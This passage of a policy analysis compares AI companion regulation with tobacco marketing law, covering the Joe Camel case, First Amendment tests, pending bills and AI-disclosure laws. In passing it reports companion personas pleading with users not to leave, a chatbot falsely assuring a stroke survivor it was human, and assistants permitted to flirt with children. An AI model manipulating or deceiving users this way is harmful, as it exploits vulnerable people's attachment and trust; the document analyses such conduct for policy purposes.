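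Since 1994, internal documents had surfaced, including a 1984 Reynolds report that, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, noted that smokers begin as early as 12 and urged a long-term commitment to "younger adult smoker programs". The FTC's membership had also changed, but Azcuenaga and Roscoe Starek, who had voted to close the case in 1994, remained and dissented. Azcuenaga thought the new material did not strengthen the case. Starek (1997), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Roscoe B. Starek, III*, added that the FTC should wait for settlement talks between the companies and the states, which might achieve the same result.

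Reynolds denied targeting children. At a congressional hearing in 1994, its chief executive had compared Joe Camel to Snoopy advertising insurance and Garfield advertising hotels, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Adults like cartoons too, so a cartoon mascot doesn't by itself show that an ad targets children. But the comparison leaves out that cigarettes, unlike insurance, are addictive and harmful to health.

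Critics of the case pointed out that teenage smoking had not risen and fallen with the campaign's budget. The Washington Examiner's *Pack of Lies* argued that smoking stayed level while spending on Joe Camel rose, then increased in several years when spending fell. However, national trends are a poor test of one campaign because prices and other brands' advertising also affect smoking, and manufacturers cut prices sharply in 1993.

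Better evidence came after the FTC had sued. Pierce (1998) reported on California adolescents who in 1993 had never smoked and said they would not. According to California Healthline's summary, *Cigarette Marketing*, the team interviewed 1,752 of them again in 1996. Those who had a favourite cigarette advertisement, or who owned or wanted a promotional item, were about three times as likely to have moved towards smoking as those who had no favourite item or could not name a brand. Adolescents who like cigarette advertisements may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, but the study established that interest in the marketing came before the move towards smoking.

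Reynolds withdrew Joe Camel in July 1997, but the FTC went ahead with the trial because it wanted an enforceable order. On 23 November 1998, after the FTC's lawyers had presented their evidence, Reynolds asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had not proved the campaign caused children to smoke. That same day, the major tobacco companies and the states signed a settlement that banned the character. The next day, the FTC's lawyers asked to drop the case.

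The FTC's *Order Dismissing Complaint* (1999) left the agency free to sue again and did not decide whether Reynolds had broken the law. The judge had written that he was not convinced the FTC needed "a definitive, statistically significant scientific study" to prove the link, and that its 2,000 exhibits or expert witnesses might provide reliable evidence. The commissioners agreed that other kinds of proof might be enough. That view would help a regulator that had a companion provider's internal documents but no clinical trial, although the commissioners' comment set no precedent because they dropped the case.

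### The Master Settlement Agreement

The *Master Settlement Agreement* of November 1998 ended lawsuits that the states had brought largely to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The tobacco companies denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the evidence. Because the companies agreed to the marketing limits by contract, the states could obtain more than they might have been able to impose by law. In *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), for example, the Supreme Court struck down much of a Massachusetts regulation on tobacco advertising.

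The agreement bans cartoons in tobacco advertising and packaging. It defines a cartoon as a depiction that uses comic exaggeration, gives human characteristics to animals or objects (or makes "similar use of anthropomorphic technique"), or gives its subject unnatural powers. The definition includes Joe Camel by name but exempts pictures already on packs, so the ordinary camel on the Camel pack could stay.

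A separate clause forbids companies from targeting people under 18 "directly or indirectly", or doing anything whose primary purpose is to increase smoking among them. The companies also gave up billboards, most branded merchandise and payments to show cigarettes in films. They agreed to pay a base amount of $1.45 billion over five years for public education about smoking.

The ban on targeting was harder to enforce than the ban on cartoons, because an official can easily recognise a cartoon but has to infer whom an advertisement is aimed at. In 2002 a California court found that Reynolds had broken the targeting clause by advertising in magazines with many teenage readers. Reynolds later introduced Camel No. 9 with advertisements that were aimed at women and had no cartoons. UC San Diego reported that, in a national study led by Pierce, the share of girls with a favourite cigarette advertisement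 rose by 10 percentage points to 44% after the campaign began, and that Camel accounted for almost all of the increase.

### Internal documents and the racketeering judgment

According to Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement*, the settlement also required the companies to put documents from the lawsuits online, and many millions became public. Other documents came from a California suit over Joe Camel that Janet Mangini, a lawyer, brought in 1991. The *Mangini report*, which analyzed those documents, argued that Reynolds designed the Joe Camel campaign mainly to attract new smokers. It also argued that teenagers pay less attention to facts and that images work better on them than information does.

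The US Justice Department used such records in a case under a racketeering law written for organised crime. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and their marketing to young people. She banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, but appeals delayed these until 2017. The documents mattered because they showed what the companies knew while they were denying it.

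Comparable material about chatbots has begun to appear. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about internal Meta documents. According to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states in demanding companies end predatory AI*, these documents had authorised Meta's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. Meta said the examples were erroneous and that it had removed them. The documents are good evidence of what Meta was willing to permit, but they do not show what it knew about the effects.

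### The 2009 Act and the tobacco treaty

In 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. The Act restricted brand sponsorship and free samples, banned most flavoured cigarettes and required companies to get permission before claiming that a product was less harmful. By then the evidence on marketing was much stronger than in 1971. The National Cancer Institute had concluded in 2008, after reviewing many kinds of studies, that tobacco advertising and promotion caused more people to smoke.

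The Act also requires companies to give the agency their documents on the health and behavioural effects of their products. The agency can demand the companies' research on marketing and how well it works. Unlike the documents that plaintiffs obtained in the 1990s, these reach the agency without a lawsuit.

Article 13 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, requires each country to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, as far as its constitution allows. The treaty defines advertising to include any commercial communication or action whose "aim, effect or likely effect" is to promote tobacco use, so a regulator does not need to prove intent. More than 180 countries and other parties have joined, but the United States has signed the treaty without ratifying it.

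### Whether the limits worked

Partial bans seem to do little, probably because companies move their spending to marketing that is still allowed, as they did after the US ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect in 1971. *The effect of tobacco advertising bans on tobacco consumption* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 2000) compared 22 wealthy countries between 1970 and 1992 and found that comprehensive bans reduced consumption by about 6%, while partial bans had little or no effect. Economists have disputed the effect of bans. *Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans* (Nelson, 2003) found no significant effect after allowing for other changes in demand. Countries that ban advertising often raise taxes and restrict smoking in public at about the same time, which makes the separate effects hard to estimate.

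Smoking among American high-school students fell from 36% in 1997 to about 4% in 2021. The Master Settlement Agreement probably contributed, but partly by raising prices, since manufacturers immediately added 45 cents a pack to help pay for it. Later surveys give no sign that the marketing limits ended brands' influence. *Cigarette Brand Preference and Pro-Tobacco Advertising Among Middle and High School Students* found that the three brands young smokers used most in 2012–2016 were still Marlboro, Newport and Camel. These were also the most popular among smokers generally, so advertising may not be the only reason young people chose them.

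Warnings work better when they are large and include pictures. Smokers tend to stop noticing small printed warnings, and the wording on American packs has not changed since the mid-1980s. A four-week American trial, *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016), randomly assigned 2,149 smokers to have either pictorial or text-only warnings on their packs. In the pictorial group, 40% tried to quit and 5.7% had not smoked for at least a week by the end of the trial, compared with 34% and 3.8% in the text-only group. These effects are useful for a cheap measure, but most smokers in both groups kept smoking.

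### How far the comparison with companions holds

Lawyers have borrowed more from tobacco litigation than from tobacco marketing rules. Mak (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its ‘Big Tobacco’ moment*, describes Florida's suit against OpenAI as part of a strategy to attack chatbots as dangerous products. Meyer, in *It’s Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, expects that restraining AI companies will take courts, regulators and whistleblowers, as it did with tobacco. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) calls AI companions unsafe and defective products, especially for children.

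Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) argues that drugs and medical devices, which companies must test before selling, are the better comparison. It would bar minors from companions altogether. Clare Huntington, a law professor quoted in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, thinks it is a mistake to treat companions only as products, because they create a new kind of relationship.

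ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) rejects the comparison with tobacco most directly. It argues that the link between cigarettes and cancer is indisputable, while research does not show that chatbots cause harm of similar magnitude. It adds that all cigarettes contain the same dangerous compounds, whereas chatbots differ from one another.

ITIF is right about the state of the evidence. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) describes chatbots as correlated with emotional and relational harms, and notes the lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Greene-Sanders, 2026), a report for Congress, suggests funding long-term studies of the effects on users and public health.

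The evidence on companions also has a different gap. In the Joe Camel case, everyone accepted that smoking harmed children, and the dispute was over whether the character led them to smoke. With companions, experiments have shown that a warmer persona increases attachment and that farewell tactics keep people talking, but it remains unproven that the extra attachment or conversation seriously harms most users. A regulator could therefore prove that a companion's design influences users, the kind of proof missing from the Joe Camel case in 1994, and still lose an unfairness case because it could not prove injury.

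Chatbots differ, as ITIF points out, which is a good argument against treating them all alike but also makes rules on particular features more practical. Reynolds's cigarettes would have been unsafe even without the camel mascot, whereas a provider can remove a persona's pleas and still sell a companion. ITIF itself cites a companion that becomes "sad" when a user fails to log in as an example of a harmful reward, though it would address the problem through parental controls.

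Companions also have benefits that a regulator would have to weigh. The 1997 complaint could allege that no benefit offset the injury smoking caused children. But companions temporarily relieve loneliness, and Browning (2026), a retired judge who is critical of them, accepts that they may also reduce anxiety. Limits on their marketing would keep some people from a product that might help them.

Nicotine dependence is much better understood than attachment to an AI companion. Nicotine is a drug that acts on the brain, and people who give it up have recognisable withdrawal symptoms. The evidence that companions have similar effects still comes mostly from users' own accounts.

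The comparison with tobacco is strongest on appeal to the young, because cartoon-style personas are common and many teenagers use companions. But when Joe Camel appeared, most states already prohibited the sale of cigarettes to minors, and appealing to children was objectionable because they were not supposed to buy the product. If minors may lawfully use a companion, a character they like is objectionable only if something else about the product makes it unsuitable for them.

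Joe Camel was only an advertisement, so Reynolds could remove him and sell the same cigarette, but a companion without its persona is a different product. Unlike Joe Camel, though, a persona can answer a child, remember what the child said and ask for money. A persona is most like an advertisement when it sells something. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) opposes advertising inside companions' conversations, where users expect intimacy and trust. A rule against selling through the persona would leave the relationship intact, and the provider could still show its prices on an ordinary screen.

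### Which tobacco rules could apply to companions

A ban on targeting minors could also cover companions that a law or the provider's own terms restrict to adults. Regulators could test for violations much as researchers and the FTC tested Joe Camel, by measuring whether children recognise and like a character, and whether it is more popular with underage users than with adults. Providers have the usage figures, and the FTC has asked seven companies for their most popular characters by age group. For companions open to teenagers, a legislature would first have to decide which features are unsuitable for teenagers.

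The ban on cartoons would have to be narrower for AI companions. Every companion gives human characteristics to software, so the settlement's definition of a cartoon would prohibit the whole product. A workable version might keep childlike characters, and characters from children's entertainment, out of the marketing of romantic companions for adults. Camel No. 9 suggests that such a rule would also need a targeting ban.

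Disclosure of internal research transfers best to AI companions, because the regulator can ask for it without first proving harm. The 2009 Act is a better model than the Master Settlement Agreement, which mostly released documents after the damage was done. But a company that does no research has none to disclose. The settlement prohibited agreements between companies to suppress research, but expressly did not require any of them to conduct it. A rule for companions would also need to require some testing.

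There is not enough evidence about AI companions to justify health warnings or a comprehensive advertising ban. The 1964 Surgeon General's report identified a specific danger that Congress could require cigarette packs to warn about, whereas a warning that companions cause dependence or depression would go beyond what the trials have shown. A comprehensive ban is justified for a product that the government wants people to stop using. A partial ban might also backfire, because providers that could no longer advertise a companion's affection would have more reason to build it into the persona.

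For the example app, the targeting ban would matter only if the app's advertisements or character appealed to minors. The cartoon ban would not affect the persona's plea, and a rule against selling through the persona would make the provider move the locked photo to an ordinary shop page. A disclosure rule would entitle the regulator to see any test the provider had run on the plea, and a testing requirement would prevent the provider from avoiding disclosure by not testing.

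## Free speech and federal limits on American rules

Tobacco companies accepted the marketing limits in the Master Settlement Agreement by contract. A legislature that imposed similar limits on companion providers would have to satisfy the First Amendment. A companion's service consists mostly of words, so providers can raise free speech objections to rules on personas as well as advertising.

### The tests courts apply

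The evidence a government needs depends on which test the court uses. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law depends on the content of speech, meaning an official has to read a message to know whether the law covers it. The government needs less evidence under the Zauderer and Central Hudson tests, named after Supreme Court cases, because they concern commercial speech.

| Test | Typical rule | What the government must show | Evidence needed |
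|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | A product safety or billing rule that does not restrict speech | A conceivable legitimate reason | Almost none, since reasonable speculation is enough |
| Zauderer | A required disclosure in commercial dealings | A reasonable link to an interest such as preventing deception, without undue burden | Proof that the statement is factual and uncontroversial |
| Central Hudson | A limit on truthful advertising | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going much too far | Proof that the harm is real and that the rule would materially reduce it |
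| Intermediate scrutiny | A rule that burdens speech regardless of its message | An important interest, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary | Good reason to think that the problem is real and the rule will help |
| Strict scrutiny | A ban on particular content | A compelling interest and the least restrictive effective means | Strong proof that the speech causes serious harm |

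Providers therefore have reason to call a persona's words fully protected speech, while states have reason to call them advertising or part of a product.

### Tobacco advertising in Lorillard

In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertisements by electric utilities that encouraged people to use electricity. It set out four questions for limits on advertising:

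1. Does the advertisement concern a lawful activity, and is it free of misleading claims? If not, the government may ban it.
2. Is the government's interest substantial?
3. Does the rule directly advance that interest?
4. Is the rule no more extensive than necessary? Later cases require only a reasonable fit.

*Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001) shows that a rule can fail even when the harm is real. Massachusetts banned outdoor advertisements for cigars and smokeless tobacco within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The Court accepted that tobacco use by minors was a serious problem and that the state had enough evidence linking it to advertising. But by the companies' estimate, the ban covered 87% to 91% of Boston, Worcester and Springfield. The Court held that the ban left companies too little opportunity to tell adults about a legal product, so it failed the fourth question.

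Massachusetts also required indoor advertisements in shops near schools to be at least five feet above the floor. That rule failed the third question as well, because some children are taller than five feet and shorter children can look up. But the Court upheld a requirement that shops keep tobacco out of customers' reach, because it governed how shops sold the product, not what they communicated.

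A state that banned all emotional advertising for companions would face a similar problem and have weaker evidence, since none of the trials tested whether such advertising makes people dependent. A ban on advertising romantic companions in children's apps would be easier to defend because it would leave providers many ways to reach adults. Under the first Central Hudson question, the First Amendment would not protect the slogan "a partner who truly cares" if the FTC proved it misleading.

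### Required disclosures

*Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require an advertiser to add factual, uncontroversial information of this kind. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply *Zauderer*'s more lenient standard to a California law that required clinics opposed to abortion to post notices about state-funded abortions.

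Recent lawsuits over social media warnings concern how far that standard extends. NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies, has challenged Minnesota's required warnings as compelled speech. In its filing, NetChoice (2026) relies on a federal court's 2025 injunction, now on appeal, against a Colorado warning requirement it calls materially similar. In November 2026, NetChoice sued New York over state-written warnings, which Foster (2026) presents in *NetChoice Sues New York* as an attempt to make websites speak for the government.

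Under Zauderer, a state could probably require the provider of an AI companion to disclose the renewal price, because the price is a plain fact. A health warning that claimed more than the trials have shown would be much harder to defend.

### Violent games and the proof of harm

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the most difficult precedent for a state that wants to protect minors from a persona. California had banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court struck the law down 7–2, holding that games receive the same protection as books and films.

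California relied on psychological studies that linked violent games to aggression. The Court found that nearly all showed correlation, not causation, and that most had flaws their authors admitted. The effects they found were very small, such as children making louder noises in the few minutes after a game. One of California's own experts had found effects of about the same size from violent cartoons, which the state did not restrict. California also argued that legislators could act on a reasonable prediction without proving causation. The Court replied that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

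Surveys that link heavy companion use to loneliness would also fail because they don't establish that the use causes the loneliness. The randomised experiments do establish causes, but none of them shows serious harm to minors.

Two of the seven justices agreed only with the result in *Brown* and warned against assuming that a new technology works like older media. That warning seems to fit a persona that remembers a child and generates its own replies better than it fit the games of 2011. NetChoice expects courts to be sceptical of such distinctions. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges a Nebraska law on minors' social media use, compares the law to past alarms over books, films, rock music and video games.

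### Curated feeds and age checks

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority still said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether a company expresses anything when it leaves those choices to AI.

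A federal judge in California made a similar distinction in August 2026 when he refused to block the state's law on addictive feeds. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), he treated personalised feeds for minors as a "mirror" of users' interests, not as the platform's speech.

This reasoning could apply to a persona whose model learned to plead because pleading kept earlier users talking, since nobody at the provider would have chosen the plea as a message. A provider that wrote a jealous character, as xAI apparently did with Ani, could more plausibly claim to have created a fictional lover. Evidence that the provider wanted the plea might therefore help a state prove manipulation but also strengthen the provider's free speech claim.

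In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to check users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to such material and the law burdened adults only incidentally. A state could probably require similar checks for companions that offer sexual content. The ruling gives less support to age checks for affectionate companions without sexual content, because minors have a right to most other speech.

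Courts have still allowed some age rules for general social media. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check law while a challenge continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). In June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio on its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, who write for Techdirt, had warned that courts would extend *Paxton* beyond pornography, and they see the Ohio ruling as an example.

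### The Garcia ruling

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered whether to dismiss the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output because users have a right to receive speech, whoever or whatever produces it. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights. But she found that it had not explained why words a language model strings together are speech, and at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that they were.

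Conway also treated the app as a product under product liability law, but only for claims about defects in its design, not claims about ideas or expression in the conversations. The lack of an age check is clearly a matter of design. A plea is harder to classify because any harm would come from a design choice that takes the form of words.

The ruling decided only whether the case could continue and does not bind other courts. The parties settled before an appeals court could review it. OpenAI has since raised a free speech defence in a suit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's output is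 speech.

### Talk therapy in Chiles v. Salazar

A state might try to avoid these questions by calling a companion's conversation a service or a form of treatment. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to defend in March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who used only conversation, had challenged a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts upheld the law as a rule on professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally.

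The Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains that the majority saw the law, as applied to talk therapy, as restricting speech based on its content and viewpoint. Colorado had allowed counsellors to support clients seeking a gender transition, as MTSU's *Chiles v. Salazar* notes, so the law favoured one side of a dispute. Colorado must now defend the law under strict scrutiny in the lower court.

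Justice Jackson's dissent warned that therapies consisting only of speech might become "effectively unregulatable", as quoted in CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*. The majority's reasoning may not reach that far. Justice Kagan agreed with the result because the law discriminated by viewpoint, according to Root (2026). Her reasoning leaves more room for viewpoint-neutral rules.

*Chiles* concerned a human speaker, so it does not settle whether software output counts as speech. But it suggests that a state cannot avoid strict scrutiny just by calling a conversation something other than speech. Even a rule against pleading may discriminate by viewpoint, because it would forbid a persona to urge the user to stay but allow it to urge the user to leave.

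### A law against the example app's plea

If a state forbade companions to make emotional appeals after a user says goodbye, the provider of the example app would argue that the persona's lines are fiction. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide what AI may say. Techdirt goes further and compares a company's decisions about what its model writes to an editor's decisions. On this view, the persona's appeal has the same protection as a plea by a character in a novel or game.

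The state would reply that it is regulating the behaviour of a commercial product. The app generates the plea to stay for one customer, when keeping that customer may earn the provider money. Nobody at the company says goodbye to the user or wishes the user would stay. Bhardwaj (2026) argues more generally in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that companies should answer for the harms their chatbots cause.

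If a court accepted the state's view, it would apply the rational basis test and almost certainly uphold the law. Legislators could rely on the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues and would not have to show the substantial injury the FTC must show in an unfairness case.

If the court accepted the provider's view, it would apply strict scrutiny and probably strike the law down, at least for adults. The short delay these pleas caused in the farewell experiments is the sort of small effect the Court dismissed in *Brown*. The provider could also point to a less restrictive option, such as a setting that turns the pleas off. A law limited to minors would serve a more compelling interest, but the state would still lack trials showing that pleas harm them.

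*Brown* makes the provider's view difficult to reject entirely, because dialogue in interactive software already counts as speech. A state could respond with a narrower law that bans pleas only on screens where users pay or cancel. It could then argue that the pleas are commercial speech and that the *Central Hudson* test applies. The experiments would be more useful in defending that law, because the state's interest would be in protecting consumers' choices rather than preventing psychological injury.

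The state could also regulate how conversations end rather than what the companion says. It could require a button that ends the conversation at once and bar the app from sending anything further until the user returns. Officials could check compliance without reading any messages, so a court would be more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny. This version seems the safest, though a provider would probably still sue. ITIF expects free speech challenges even to time limits on chatbots, because such limits restrict access to speech.

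No court appears to have ruled on a constitutional challenge to a state companion law. The closest cases concern social media design. NetChoice has challenged an Arkansas law against design features that could "cause" users to become addicted, develop an eating disorder or die by suicide, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). It has also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont law, according to Dickerson's *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (2026). Rulings in those cases on whether design features are speech would probably guide judges who consider New York's bans on companion features.

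### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override, or preempt, a state law even if it satisfies the First Amendment. In *Lorillard*, a federal labelling law preempted Massachusetts's restrictions on cigarette advertisements, so the Court's free speech ruling on advertising covered only cigars and smokeless tobacco.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify these laws and make the states that have them ineligible for some broadband funding. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order's effect depends on the lawsuits, the funding restrictions and any action by Congress.

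The order also called for federal legislation that would override state AI laws but spare child safety protections. That exception does not apply to the task force's lawsuits, and it would not cover state laws meant to protect lonely adults.

Congress has so far been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft targets state laws on AI development. It might therefore not cover a rule on how a finished companion responds to a goodbye, but a ban on training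 models to prolong conversations would be at greater risk of being overridden.

A September Senate draft would also override state AI laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of these proposals appears to have become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to outlast the November midterm elections, though the new Congress could adopt a federal standard.

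### Federal companion bills

Members of Congress have also proposed rules for chatbots, nearly all of them concerning minors. The table shows the main bills and how far they had progressed.

| Bill | Main provisions on chatbots | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bans companions for minors, requires age checks and makes some sexual or dangerous interactions with minors a crime | Passed a Senate committee in April 2026 |
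| KIDS Act | Combines chatbot rules, including crisis referrals, with wider online safety measures | Passed the House in June 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Lets parents limit time and switch off rewards and notifications, and bans targeted advertising | Introduced in April 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Sets federal rules on child safety, privacy and parents' control | Introduced in June 2026 |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Requires parental safeguards and bars romantic interactions with children | Introduced in July 2026 |

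The GUARD Act, sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the strictest of these. Besides its rules for minors, it would require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are neither human nor licensed professionals (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Medill reported that the committee approved the bill 22 to 0, but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

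The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. *Paxton* supports the GUARD Act's provisions on sexual content for minors, but the act's ban also covers companions that offer only friendship. If these companions' output is speech, the government would need the kind of proof of harm that California lacked in *Brown*. ITIF says age checks would also cut off adults who cannot prove their age or want to stay anonymous. Civil liberties groups object that the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

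The two chambers also disagree over how strict the rules should be. The House passed the KIDS Act by a large majority, but the Senate had different versions of some of the act's measures, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots in August, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

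A Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act the same day (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). ITIF says the bill's central idea is a duty on services to prevent and reduce harm to minors through their design. It objects that this duty is vague, and that companies afraid of lawsuits would block useful conversations about mental health or sexuality.

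The GUARD Act would end a 14-year-old's access to the example app, while the CHATBOT Act would give parents more control over how the app draws the child back. Neither bill appears to forbid the persona's plea to an adult user.

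## Notices that the companion is not human

The most common rule for AI companions is a duty to tell users that they are talking to software. Tobey and colleagues found it in all 12 state companion laws they compared. The duty is easy to enforce because a state only has to show that the notice was missing, late or hard to see, not that anyone was harmed.

### What the laws require

New York's rule has applied since November 2025. According to the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), a provider must tell every user, in speech or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* adds that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but that users cannot sue.

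California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires providers to tell adults that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was. An app that openly sells AI partners therefore probably does not have to tell most adults. Providers have stricter duties toward users they know are minors. They must also tell all users that companions may not be suitable for some minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

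| Law | In force | Notice to adults | Notice to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | At the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours | The same |
| California | January 2026 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | An AI disclosure, then a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious that the system is an AI | The same |
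| Oregon | January 2027 | Only if a reasonable person would believe the chatbot was human | Much as in California, but also when the provider has reason to believe the user is a minor |
| Washington | January 2027 | At the start and every three hours | At the start and every hour |

Washington's hourly notices apply if the provider knows that the user is a minor or directs the companion at minors. The state also requires providers to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, even when a user asks, or otherwise contradicting the notice. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists this requirement among the duties owed to all users. Several other states have such a rule only for minors.

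Few users will see a three-hour reminder. The social users of AI surveyed for *Self-Expansion Through AI* averaged about 47 minutes a day. Someone who opened an app ten times a day for 20 minutes each time would exceed three hours, but might never have a "continuing" interaction long enough to trigger the notice. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that California's law does not specify how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour count. Gluck also expects that some providers may show Washington's hourly notice to everyone, because that is simpler than running separate timers for adults and minors.

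The example app's plea would not contradict any of these notices, since a persona can beg the user to stay without claiming to be human. It would have contradicted the notice proposed in an earlier bill published by the New York State Senate. That bill would have required the provider to state that the companion was a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion", in bold capitals if the notice was in writing. The enacted law does not require that statement.

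### What the notices are meant to do

In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), New York legislator Alex Bores said that people know they are talking to an AI but begin to react as if it were a person, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) gives more weight to confusion, at least among minors. In the bill's findings, the legislature warns that companions may blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction, which could lead to emotional dependency.

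Some people are deceived. Thongbue Wongbandue, a stroke survivor, set out to meet a chatbot that had assured him it was a real person. A clear and repeated notice could matter a great deal for someone in his position, and so could a rule against such false assurances.

Most users know that a chatbot is an AI without being told. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot, and at least 98% of each group knew afterwards that it was an AI, including a group that had seen no label. In that group, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one. Customers of companion apps are probably at least as well informed, since most of them sought out an AI partner.

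People can become attached to a companion even when they know it is not human, which is a problem for any rule that relies on that knowledge to prevent attachment. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companions and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found the same pattern in online discussions, where people gave these conversations emotional significance while knowing they were talking to an AI. Online posts cannot show how common such attachment is.

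### Experiments on identity notices

Telling people that they are talking to an AI reduces closeness if they would otherwise believe they were talking to a human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students at German universities spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers had been written in advance, some by people and some by a language model. The researchers told some students that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who or what had written the answers.

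Among the 334 students in this comparison, average closeness was 4.17 for those who believed the partner was human and 3.72 for those who believed it was an AI, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The second group also wrote answers that were about 8% shorter, but their closeness to the partner still rose by about one point during the session. The label weakened the bond by changing what students believed, which a notice in a companion app would rarely do.

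The effect seems to disappear when a label is compared with no label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Some saw a permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human." They trusted the chatbot as much as people who saw no banner did, felt just as understood and cared for, and were just as likely to want to use it again.

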